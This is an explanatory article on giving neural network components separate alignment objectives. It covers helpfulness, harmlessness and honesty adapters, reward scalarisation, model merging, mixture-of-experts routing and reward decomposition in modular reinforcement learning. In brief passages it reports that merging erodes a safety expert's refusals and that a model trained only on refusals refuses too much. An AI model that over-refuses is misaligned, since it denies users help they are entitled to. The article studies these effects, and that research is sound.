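# Neural networks whose components are trained for different alignment objectives

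## What it means to give components different objectives

Developers want an AI assistant built on a language model to do what users ask, but not to help with crimes or make up facts. They usually use joint training, which adjusts one set of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training changes) to meet all these demands together, often using a single score that combines them. Some researchers propose instead training a separate part of the assistant for each demand and combining the parts afterwards.

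One way to give components different objectives is to freeze a language model's weights and add three small sets of extra weights, one trained on helpful answers, another on harmless answers and the third on honest answers. A rule then determines how much each set contributes to a given reply. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, built a system roughly like this, called TrinityX.

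A component is a part of a system with its own trainable parameters, such as a set of extra weights or even a whole model. Its objective is the reward, loss or constraint that developers train it to satisfy. Separately trained components are compatible if they still meet their objectives when they run together. Researchers don't yet know whether anything guarantees compatibility.

### Helpful, harmless and honest

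The three words come from work at the AI developer Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task clearly and concisely, asks for details it lacks, and suggests a different approach when the request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to aid dangerous acts (ideally even when the request is disguised), and takes care with sensitive advice.

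These definitions overlap, which makes it harder to train a separate component for each. Askell and colleagues ask for an attempt at the task only "as long as this isn't harmful", so a component that fully met their definition of helpful would have to recognise harm. What counts as harmful depends on who is asking, where and when. Honesty looks easier to isolate, since they judged it more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness and thought some of its training might need no human input. They also expected the three to conflict, and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise.

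### Training on one blended reward

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers commonly fine-tune it on human preferences, as Bai and colleagues (2022) did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies at each stage. A second network, the reward model, learned from such choices to give any reply a numerical score.

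The company Cohere, in *Command A* (2025), its report on the language model of that name, describes training a reward model of the standard Bradley–Terry type. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then shifts the assistant towards high-scoring replies. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model they started with. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped the numeric reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to check, and instead has the language model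 itself judge replies using written rubrics.

With several objectives there are several rewards, and joint training needs one number. A preference vector supplies the exchange rate. It is a list of non-negative weights, summing to one, that says how much each objective should count. Linear scalarisation is the weighted sum that results:

$$R = w_1 r_{\text{helpful}} + w_2 r_{\text{harmless}} + w_3 r_{\text{honest}}$$

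With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reply that scores 4, 1 and 2 earns 2.7.

Joint training works fairly well, so it is a real alternative to the separated design. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could far more easily provoke harmful replies from models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences were very helpful and much less harmful. The study did not reward honesty separately, but it told the workers judging helpfulness to pick the more helpful and honest reply.

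### Moving the weighting out of training

In the separated design, developers weigh the objectives after training. The components are often adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$, LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8, whose thin matrices are eight numbers wide, holds 65,536 for the same layer, or about 0.4% as many. Three adapters therefore take up little storage, and a developer can remove one without changing the base model.

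Each adapter is trained on an extreme preference vector, such as (1, 0, 0) for helpfulness or (0, 1, 0) for harmlessness, and the combination rule produces every balance in between. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) object in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that methods combining ready-made experts (components that work in parallel) assemble these intermediate trade-offs when the model runs and never optimise them. Unless the developer adds another round of training, the assembled system is never rewarded for behaving well.

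Researchers use dominance to compare trade-offs without first choosing weights for the objectives. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (Peitz and Hotegni, 2024) says that one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so improving one objective there means worsening another. The scores below are invented, and they leave out honesty to keep the table small.

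| Candidate model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 85 | 62.5 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 40 | 45 | No, B is better on both |

No other model dominates model B, yet no preference vector selects it, because A has the highest weighted score when helpfulness has a weight above about 0.52, and C does below that. Weighted sums have this problem whenever the Pareto front bends inwards. Peitz and Hotegni describe an alternative that turns all objectives but one into constraints. A developer who requires a harmlessness score of at least 50 and then maximises helpfulness gets model B. The form of the rule can therefore matter as much as its weights, both in joint training and when components are trained separately.

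### The case for separation

Advocates of separate modules expect less interference during training. Kashyap and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a whole model often causes catastrophic forgetting, where training on one objective undoes earlier gains on another, and that separate modules avoid this because none of them overwrites shared weights. The argument is strongest against training on one objective after another. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, credits joint training with reducing forgetting too, since no subject is absent from training for long. Joint training cannot remove a real conflict, where the same change to the weights helps one objective and hurts another, and separate training only postpones that conflict until someone combines the modules.

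Parts are also replaceable, at least in principle. Cohere trained its experts separately so that teams could work at their own pace, each choosing the data and training settings that suited its own area. The company tracked about 500 evaluation metrics for the final model and thought a centralised process would have been much less practical. But a new part calls for a new round of tests on the whole, and in *Command A* Cohere names evaluation, not merging, as the bottleneck. (Merging means combining several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights.)

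The balance between objectives should be adjustable without retraining, but the evidence is mixed. Cohere found that giving an expert more weight usually improved the model in that expert's area, but the damage in other areas was much harder to predict. Adjusting the balance also doesn't require separate components. Lee and colleagues compared the computing time needed to cover the range between harmlessness and helpfulness on one dataset. Eleven jointly trained models, one for each preference vector, took about 102 GPU hours. Training two single-objective experts and merging them took 18.5 hours. Lee and colleagues' own method, a single model that is given the preference vector in its prompt, took just under 9 hours.

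The remaining argument for separate objectives is that people can inspect them. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who tested ways of balancing safety against performance in a toy problem about breakable bottles, argue more generally for agents with several objectives. They hope each objective will check the others, so that an agent pursuing human happiness, for example, does not achieve it by taking away human autonomy. A commenter on their essay asked whether this was just ordinary training with a more complicated single objective, since any formula that combines the values is itself an objective. The commenter thought the approach still had two advantages, that a person can look at the separate values and can change the formula while the system runs. That seems right, but both advantages require the system to keep the values separate, and adding three adapters together into one set of weights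 does not keep them separate.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that adding objectives exponentially increases the number of ways they can balance out, which may make behaviour harder to predict. They also acknowledge that the objectives need a common numerical scale, or one will dominate the rest. All four arguments are best read as claims to test.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

The main worry is that each component passes its own test but the combined system still fails. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It merged five fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model in ten different ways. The versions specialised in multilingual tasks, coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety. The safety model scored 83.4 on safety by itself, against 32.6 for the base model, but the merged models scored between 41.0 and 50.6. The best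 merge for safety therefore kept only about a third of the safety model's gain over the base model. The best merge for mathematics kept about two thirds of the mathematics model's gain, and the best for coding kept more than four fifths of the coding model's gain.

A result from one safety expert may not generalise, but *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports similar results for models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. Models merged by plain averaging of the experts' weights refused at most 25% of the requests in HarmBench, a test set of harmful prompts. Methods that first discard part of each expert's changes preserved more refusals. One procedure chose experts by their effect on accuracy and did not measure safety, so it may have left out the safety expert when refusals lowered accuracy.

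Separately trained components do not always clash, however. When Wang and colleagues merged five LoRA experts in coding, mathematics and question answering on an 8-billion-parameter model, the merged model scored within about one point of the experts' own average. A system can also keep its components separate and choose among them for each prompt.

Cohere's experience suggests that making separately trained experts compatible may require a step back towards joint training. Its engineers left out one expert at a time to find "collisions", cases where one expert damaged the performance of others. Small differences in style or formatting between experts were enough to cause them. The engineers fixed this by mixing a small amount of data from other areas into each expert's training. They concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was.

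### How far practice has got

Most experiments with separate components for alignment objectives use models of about 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B for every method they compared, and Kashyap and colleagues used four base models of about that size. Results from these models may not carry over to much larger ones such as DeepSeek's larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time.

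Among developers' own documents, *Command A* comes closest to the design, at a much larger scale (111 billion parameters). Cohere trained a safety expert separately and merged it with experts in other areas by weighted averaging. But the safety expert had a mixed objective. Cohere trained it on examples of refusal and on preferences for helpful answers at the same time, because a model that learns only refusals will refuse too much. Cohere also states that merging "does not guarantee" alignment with human preferences, and it finished by jointly fine-tuning the merged model. This final stage improved the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully more than any other stage did.

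Other large developers separate skills rather than alignment objectives. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model, on its own outputs, to imitate them. The training loss is a weighted sum of the model's differences from each specialist, so this stage again uses linear scalarisation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained in a similar way, and notes that developers must decide how to handle conflicts between the specialists. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes a growing number of projects that train specialised variants and then consolidate them.

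Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a different division of labour. The two products share the same weights, which Anthropic fine-tuned towards the values in a written constitution. Fable 5 also has additional classifiers that detect requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and an older model takes over when the cybersecurity classifiers are triggered. Some of the safety work is therefore done by components outside the model that writes the answers. Anthropic has not disclosed that model's architecture or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

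## Choosing between separate inputs, skills and objectives

A modular network has separate components, but these need not have separate objectives. Engineers can divide the work by input (one component for children's voices, another for men's), by skill (one for mathematics, another for coding) or by objective (one for harmlessness, another for honesty). Most modular networks divide inputs or skills, and their developers train every component on one shared loss, a number that measures how wrong the whole network's output is. A shared loss penalises components that work badly together, whereas separate objectives do not.

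### The 1991 mixture of experts

When a single network learns several subtasks, a change that helps with one often hurts another, so the network learns slowly and does poorly on new data. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed dividing the training cases among several small networks, called experts. Another small network, the router (which they called a gating network), gives each expert a non-negative weight for each input, and the weights sum to one. The router and the experts are trained together, and no one decides in advance which expert should handle which cases.

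Whether the experts specialise depends on the error function. Write $d$ for the desired output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for its weight. Earlier systems measured the error of the blended output:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Suppose the target is 1 and two equally weighted experts output 2 and 0. Their blend is 1, so the error is 0 and training changes neither expert, although both are wrong. When the error is measured on the blend, each expert learns to cancel the others' mistakes, and whenever one changes, the rest have a new error to correct. Training can even push an expert away from the target, an objection Hinton illustrates in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*. With outputs of 1.5 and −0.5, for example, the blend is 0.5, so training raises both outputs, including the one that is already too high.

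Jacobs and colleagues instead added up each expert's own error, weighted by the router:

$$E_{\text{own}} = \sum_i p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

For the outputs 2 and 0 this error is 1. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer. The other experts affect its learning only through the router, which can change how strongly an expert learns from a case but not in which direction. The router gives more weight to any expert whose error is below the weighted average, and the system tends to end up with one expert per case.

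For their experiments they used a third function, which worked better:

$$E_{\log} = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}$$

This is 0.5 in the same example. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer when the system picks one expert at random according to the weights and adds bell-shaped noise to that expert's output. Its advantage shows early in training. If two equally weighted experts miss the target by 1 and by 3, $E_{\text{own}}$ gives the worse expert a correction three times as large as the better one's, while $E_{\log}$ gives the better expert a correction about 18 times as large as the worse one's, so that expert soon takes over the case.

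All three functions produce a single number for the whole system, so the experts never have different objectives, even though they come to differ. In a footnote, Jacobs and colleagues mention an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel (1989), who trained each expert separately on a subtask chosen beforehand. That system is closer to what people now propose for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

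### What the first experts learned

Jacobs and colleagues tested their design on recordings of 75 speakers pronouncing four vowels, which form two pairs of similar sounds. The input was two formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. They trained on 50 speakers and tested on the other 25. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between vowels. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters. They ran each system 25 times, training until it reached the same average error in each run.

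| System | Correct on new speakers | Average passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned about twice as fast but were no more accurate. In a typical run, one expert handled one pair of vowels and one or two others handled the second pair, while the router gave the remaining experts almost no weight.

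On a harder version of the task, with ten vowels, the mixture did improve accuracy. Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* reports that it misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels, compared with 23.3% for a single network. The router's input also strongly affected how the experts divided the work. A router that received only the formants grouped vowels by tongue position. When the router received the speaker's identity instead, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, though the women were spread over several experts.

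Experts can also specialise in whole tasks. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained three experts to report either what an object was or where it was, and gave the router an input indicating which task applied. The router always assigned the "where" task to the simplest expert, which had no hidden units but could still solve it, and the "what" task to a larger one. This is perhaps the most encouraging early result for dividing tasks cleanly between experts, but each question had one right answer and the router did not have to infer which question applied.

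### Sparse layers in current language models

Language models now use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a sparse layer runs only a few of its experts on each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

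Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $h_i(x)$ is the router's score for expert $i$, and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $k$ is 2, the layer outputs $0.6E_1(x) + 0.3E_2(x)$ and does not run the third expert. Some models rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one.

Without a correction, a few experts attract most of the tokens and the others hardly learn, a failure that *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) calls routing collapse. Developers usually respond by adding a balancing term to the loss. In the notation of *Self-Routing* (2026), $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is now the average probability that the router gives it:

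$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i$$

With four experts and one expert per token, $N \sum f_i p_i$ is 1 when tokens are spread evenly across the experts and 4 when every token goes to the same expert with certainty. This quantity, weighted by the coefficient $\alpha$, is the second of the loss's two terms. It measures how tokens are distributed and treats all experts alike. DeepSeek mostly uses an adjustable bias on each expert's score instead, and *DeepSeek-V4* keeps only a very small balancing term to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

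Some sparse layers also have shared experts, which run on every input, whatever the router decides. The layer adds their outputs to the weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{s \in \text{shared}} E_s(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) combined shared experts with much smaller routed ones. The shared experts hold knowledge that many inputs need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Splitting 16 experts into 64 smaller ones, and running eight at a time instead of two, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has one shared and 384 routed experts in each layer and runs six of the routed ones per token. By contrast, the Qwen3-235B-A22B model has 128 experts per layer, runs eight and has no shared expert, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*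 (2026). A shared expert is an obvious candidate for safety training because the router cannot bypass it.

### Specialisation without an assignment

Lasy and colleagues found that experts in the layers they measured of two sparse models had some thematic coherence but mostly handled unrelated kinds of text. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with one coherent subject, such as medicine or poetry, would have all 20 features in one group, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B.

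Load balancing may contribute to this. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the balancing term pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

Individual neurons inside the experts do specialise by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to processing chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. But the neurons for one domain are spread across many experts, alongside neurons for other domains. In small image classifiers, whole experts can specialise much more clearly. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes of image.

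None of this assigns an objective to an expert. A developer who trains a sparse model on one loss cannot choose which expert will learn to recognise dangerous requests, or whether any single expert will. The developer also has no standard for testing that expert later, because training scored only the model's final prediction. A sparse layer adds up its experts' outputs before that prediction, so training it resembles training on the blended error that Jacobs and colleagues rejected, and an expert can be useless alone and still improve the sum. However, the experts have learned to produce good predictions together. A component trained on harmlessness alone can be tested against that objective, but it has not been trained to work with the other components.

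### Four design choices

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) sorts modular systems by four choices, which a developer can make more or less independently.

A module can perform its computation by changing the weights of an existing model, as a LoRA adapter does, by adding learned vectors to the model's input, or by inserting extra layers. Adding vectors requires the fewest parameters but makes both training and running the model less efficient.

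Routing determines which modules are active. A fixed rule works when the developer knows which module each task needs. A learned router makes that knowledge unnecessary, but it brings unstable training, overfitting and the collapse onto a few modules described above. Pfeiffer and colleagues consider learned routing the only option when tasks don't correspond neatly to skills. Routing can also be hard, which turns each module on or off, or soft, which gives every module a weight.

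Aggregation combines the active modules by averaging their weights, averaging their outputs, placing their learned inputs side by side, or running them in sequence so that each works on the output of the previous one. The choice matters for alignment because a safety component remains separate at run time if the system combines outputs, but not if a developer has averaged the weights into one model.

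The last choice is whether to train all modules together, add new modules one after another while freezing the old ones, or attach modules to a finished model. Joint training is common even where the modules look very independent. For example, *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes systems in which a router sends an input through a series of modules, and the router and modules learn together from the final result.

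These four choices do not determine what each module's loss should measure. A designer who attaches three adapters to a frozen model and averages their outputs can train all three on a single loss or give each its own.

### One expert per reasoning step

Liu, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)*, divided the work of answering safely into steps. The model first analyses the question for risks, then writes itself guidance for a safe reply, and then answers. Each step has its own LoRA expert, and a shared expert works on all of them. For a token $x$ in a given step, a layer with original weights $W_0$ outputs

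$$W_0 x + \alpha E_{\text{step}}\, x + (1-\alpha) E_{\text{share}}\, x$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The routing needs no learned router, since the model writes a marker at the start of each step and the marker switches on the matching expert. Liu and colleagues trained all the experts with one loss, the ordinary loss for predicting text, on 6,000 examples that a model had generated and checked for safety. The experts therefore have different jobs but a common objective.

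On a test set of conversations, the original 7-billion-parameter model gave harmless answers 49% of the time. An ordinary single adapter, trained on the same step-by-step examples, raised this to 90.9%, and the full design reached 94.5%. Most of the improvement came from the training examples, and the division into experts added a few points. A version in which a learned router chose an expert for every token scored 92.9%.

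Without the shared expert, the score fell to 87.5%, below that of the single adapter. Removing it also halves the number of active adapters, so lost capacity could explain part of the drop. But doubling the size of the single adapter had raised its score by only 0.1 points, which suggests that sharing an expert across the steps mattered more than capacity.

Liu and colleagues also trained three separate models, one per step. These did better than one model trained on all the steps, and the mixture with a shared expert did better still. So components trained separately can work together, at least when they run in sequence and each only has to process the previous one's text. Helpfulness and harmlessness components that act on the same word at the same time depend on each other much more closely.

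### One expert per group of people

*Congressional AI*, an undergraduate thesis (Ramji, 2024), proposed training adapters in parallel and choosing among them when the model runs. One version has an adapter for each cluster of tasks, such as translation or summarisation. The other has an adapter for each group of people or persona, trained on that group's preferences. A prompt about one group's views would go to that group's adapter, and a general prompt would go to all the adapters.

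Suppose a population has two groups. The first, with 60% of the people, prefers answer A to answer B by 80 to 20, and the second, with the other 40%, prefers B to A by 70 to 30. Ramji would train one adapter to reproduce each group's ratio, then combine the adapters to represent everyone. The population as a whole prefers A by 60 to 40, but a plain average of the two adapters' ratios gives 55 to 45, so the combination has to account for group size.

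The group adapters all have the same type of objective, but each is trained to match a different group's preferences. This allows for disagreement about what is harmful, which separate components for helpfulness and harmlessness would hide. Ramji notes that one group may take offence at what another accepts. But a group with a permissive standard of harm gets a permissive adapter, and the design has no separate component to set a minimum standard.

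The thesis's experiments cover only clusters of tasks, so they don't test the group version. Ramji also asks whether the members of a group really share one preference ratio, and how finely to divide the population. Adding a router means the assembled model needs further fine-tuning, because the router has not been trained with the experts. An alternative that needs less computation is to store some training examples for each adapter and pick the adapters whose examples most resemble the prompt.

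### One expert per objective

TrinityX, which has separate adapters for helpful, harmless and honest answers, divides the work by objective. The boundary between skills and objectives is not always sharp. DeepSeek trained specialists in mathematics and coding, each with its own reward. It also trained specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, whose rewards differ in how heavily they penalise long answers. Two of these specialists can have the same skill and differ in objective only in the sense that their rewards differ.

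Alignment objectives apply to the same prompt at the same time, which inputs and skills mostly do not. A vowel comes from a man or a child, so a router can send it to one expert. But a question about how much paracetamol an adult can safely take needs an answer that is useful, true and careful. Choosing one expert would leave out two of those objectives, so the system has to blend the experts' outputs. It then faces the reverse of the problem that Jacobs and colleagues found with blending. With the outputs of 2 and 0 and a target of 1, the blend was right although each expert was wrong. When experts have separate objectives, each can be right by its own standard and still contribute to a wrong blend. No shared loss corrects this error unless developers add one, for instance by training a router over the finished experts.

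### What speaks for each choice

If the only aim is a safer model, the evidence here favours a shared loss. Liu and colleagues got their best results when the experts trained together, and the step markers meant they didn't have to train a router. Dividing by step suits work with visible stages, while dividing by input works better when cases interfere with one another in training and the input itself shows which expert to use, as with the vowels. Neither arrangement lets a developer adjust harmlessness after training.

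Experts for different groups make sense when the conflict is between people and a developer wants to serve each group's views rather than average them across groups. These experts would still need a separate minimum standard for safety.

Separate objectives are worth the extra difficulty mainly when someone needs to test, replace or reweight one objective after training. A bank might want stricter honesty than a games company using the same base model, or a regulator might ask for evidence about the safety component alone. A shared loss is poorly suited to these purposes because it doesn't produce a separate component for honesty or safety. Without a shared loss, though, the developer has to make the components compatible by some other means. Reinforcement learning researchers tried to do this with separate rewards long before anyone applied the idea to language models.

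## Training reward-specific agents and adding up their values

In modular reinforcement learning, several learners, called sub-agents, share control of one agent. Each sub-agent has its own reward, but the agent can take only one action at a time. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. One sub-agent gets a reward for eating, and the other gets a penalty for meeting the wolf. An arbitrator, the rule that turns the sub-agents' preferences into one action, moves the rabbit north, south, east or west.

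Researchers first split rewards this way to make learning easier, rather than to make agents safer. A state describes the agent's situation, which for the rabbit consists of its own position, the food's and the wolf's. Each position can be any of 25 cells, so there are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. The food sub-agent can ignore the wolf and the wolf sub-agent can ignore the food, so each has 625 states to learn about.

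### Q-values

At each step, an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

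$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the immediate reward, $r_1$ is the next one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the chance events that may follow. A Q-value therefore depends on who will choose the later actions. A single agent chooses them itself, but with several sub-agents, the main difficulty is determining who will choose them.

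### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple way to combine sub-agents. The system repeats four steps:

1. Each sub-agent observes the current state, or the part of it that affects its own reward.
2. It reports a Q-value for every possible action, based on its own reward alone.
3. The arbitrator adds up the reported Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum.
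4. Each sub-agent observes what happened, receives its own reward and updates its Q-values.

In symbols, the arbitrator chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Russell and Zimdars argue that this works better than having each sub-agent recommend an action. Some invented values for the rabbit illustrate one reason.

| Action | Food sub-agent | Wolf sub-agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 |
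| East | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| South | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Each sub-agent's full list of values shows that east is nearly as good as its highest-valued action. If the two sub-agents reported only their highest-valued actions, the arbitrator would have to choose between north and south.

Adding works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the system's total reward is the sum of the sub-agents' rewards, and they all use the same discount, then for any one policy

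$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i Q^\pi_i(s,a)$$

The arbitrator then compares the same totals as a single agent trained on the summed reward, so it makes the same choices. Q-decomposition therefore still optimises the summed reward. This is linear scalarisation, with every objective weighted equally unless the designer scales some of the rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which favours keeping objectives separate, concedes that a fixed formula can reduce several drives to a single reward.

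### Why the sub-agents must predict what the system will do

The equation above has the same $\pi$ on both sides, so each sub-agent has to estimate its own reward under the policy the whole system follows. Whether a sub-agent does this depends on how it learns.

After each step, a sub-agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two standard learning methods define that value differently. In Q-learning, sub-agent $i$ uses the action that it rates highest itself:

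$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')$$

In Sarsa, it uses the action $a_{\text{next}}$ that the system actually takes in the new state $s'$:

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Russell and Zimdars showed that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if every sub-agent learns by Sarsa. If each learns by Q-learning, the system's behaviour is suboptimal, because each sub-agent learns values that would be correct only if it alone chose every later action.

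A small example shows how badly this can go. An agent stands one step from a goal on its left and one step from a goal on its right. The left goal is worth 1 to one sub-agent and nothing to the other, and the right goal is the reverse. Reaching either goal ends the episode. The agent can also wait, and the discount is 0.9. Q-learning produces these values:

| Action | Left-goal sub-agent | Right-goal sub-agent | Sum |
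|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The left-goal sub-agent rates waiting at 0.9 because the agent could still go left on the next step, and the right-goal sub-agent rates it at 0.9 because the agent could still go right. Each value is correct by itself, but the agent cannot go both ways. The arbitrator picks waiting, which leaves the agent in the same state with the same values, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

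Suppose the sub-agents learn with Sarsa, and the system waits once and then moves left. Waiting is worth 0.9 to the left-goal sub-agent and 0 to the other, a total of 0.9, so moving immediately is better. No other policy can make waiting look better than moving, because the agent can collect only one of the two rewards and waiting is therefore never worth more than 0.9 in total.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to taking the maximum before adding the values. The system should add first and then take the maximum, which gives 1 for the next step in this example. With separate Q-learning, each sub-agent takes its own maximum and the arbitrator then adds these, which gives 2. If the goals are worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is greater than both $r_1$ and $r_2$. Two equal goals cause this at any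 discount factor above 0.5, and goals worth 3 and 1 cause it above 0.75. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting has a strictly higher total value than moving toward either goal.

Something similar could happen when a helpfulness component and a harmlessness component write a reply together. If each has learned to rate openings as if it will write the rest alone, both might rate a vague opening highly, since one would follow it with an answer and the other with a refusal. The combined system could then keep putting off the choice between answering and refusing.

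### Getting stuck in larger worlds

Laroche and colleagues call a state where this happens an attractor. Attractors can occur even without a goal that ends the episode. Suppose fruits lie two steps to the north, east and west of an agent, with a wall to the south and no diagonal moves. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With separate Q-learning and a discount of 0.9, a step towards a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.36, while walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall, although it could eat all three fruits.

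Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues observed this behaviour in a trained system in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Their grid world contained cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, with a separate set of Q-values for each. The agent trained with separate Q-learning reached the cell next to the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and any chance of collecting gold. The gold values for hitting the wall were computed as if the agent would then fetch the gold, and the treasure values as if it would then take the treasure.

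A lower discount factor removes attractors in some settings. Laroche and colleagues proved that no attractors exist if the world is deterministic, every action can be undone, no reward is negative and the discount factor is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.00002 of its full value, compared with 0.35 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent almost ignores distant rewards.

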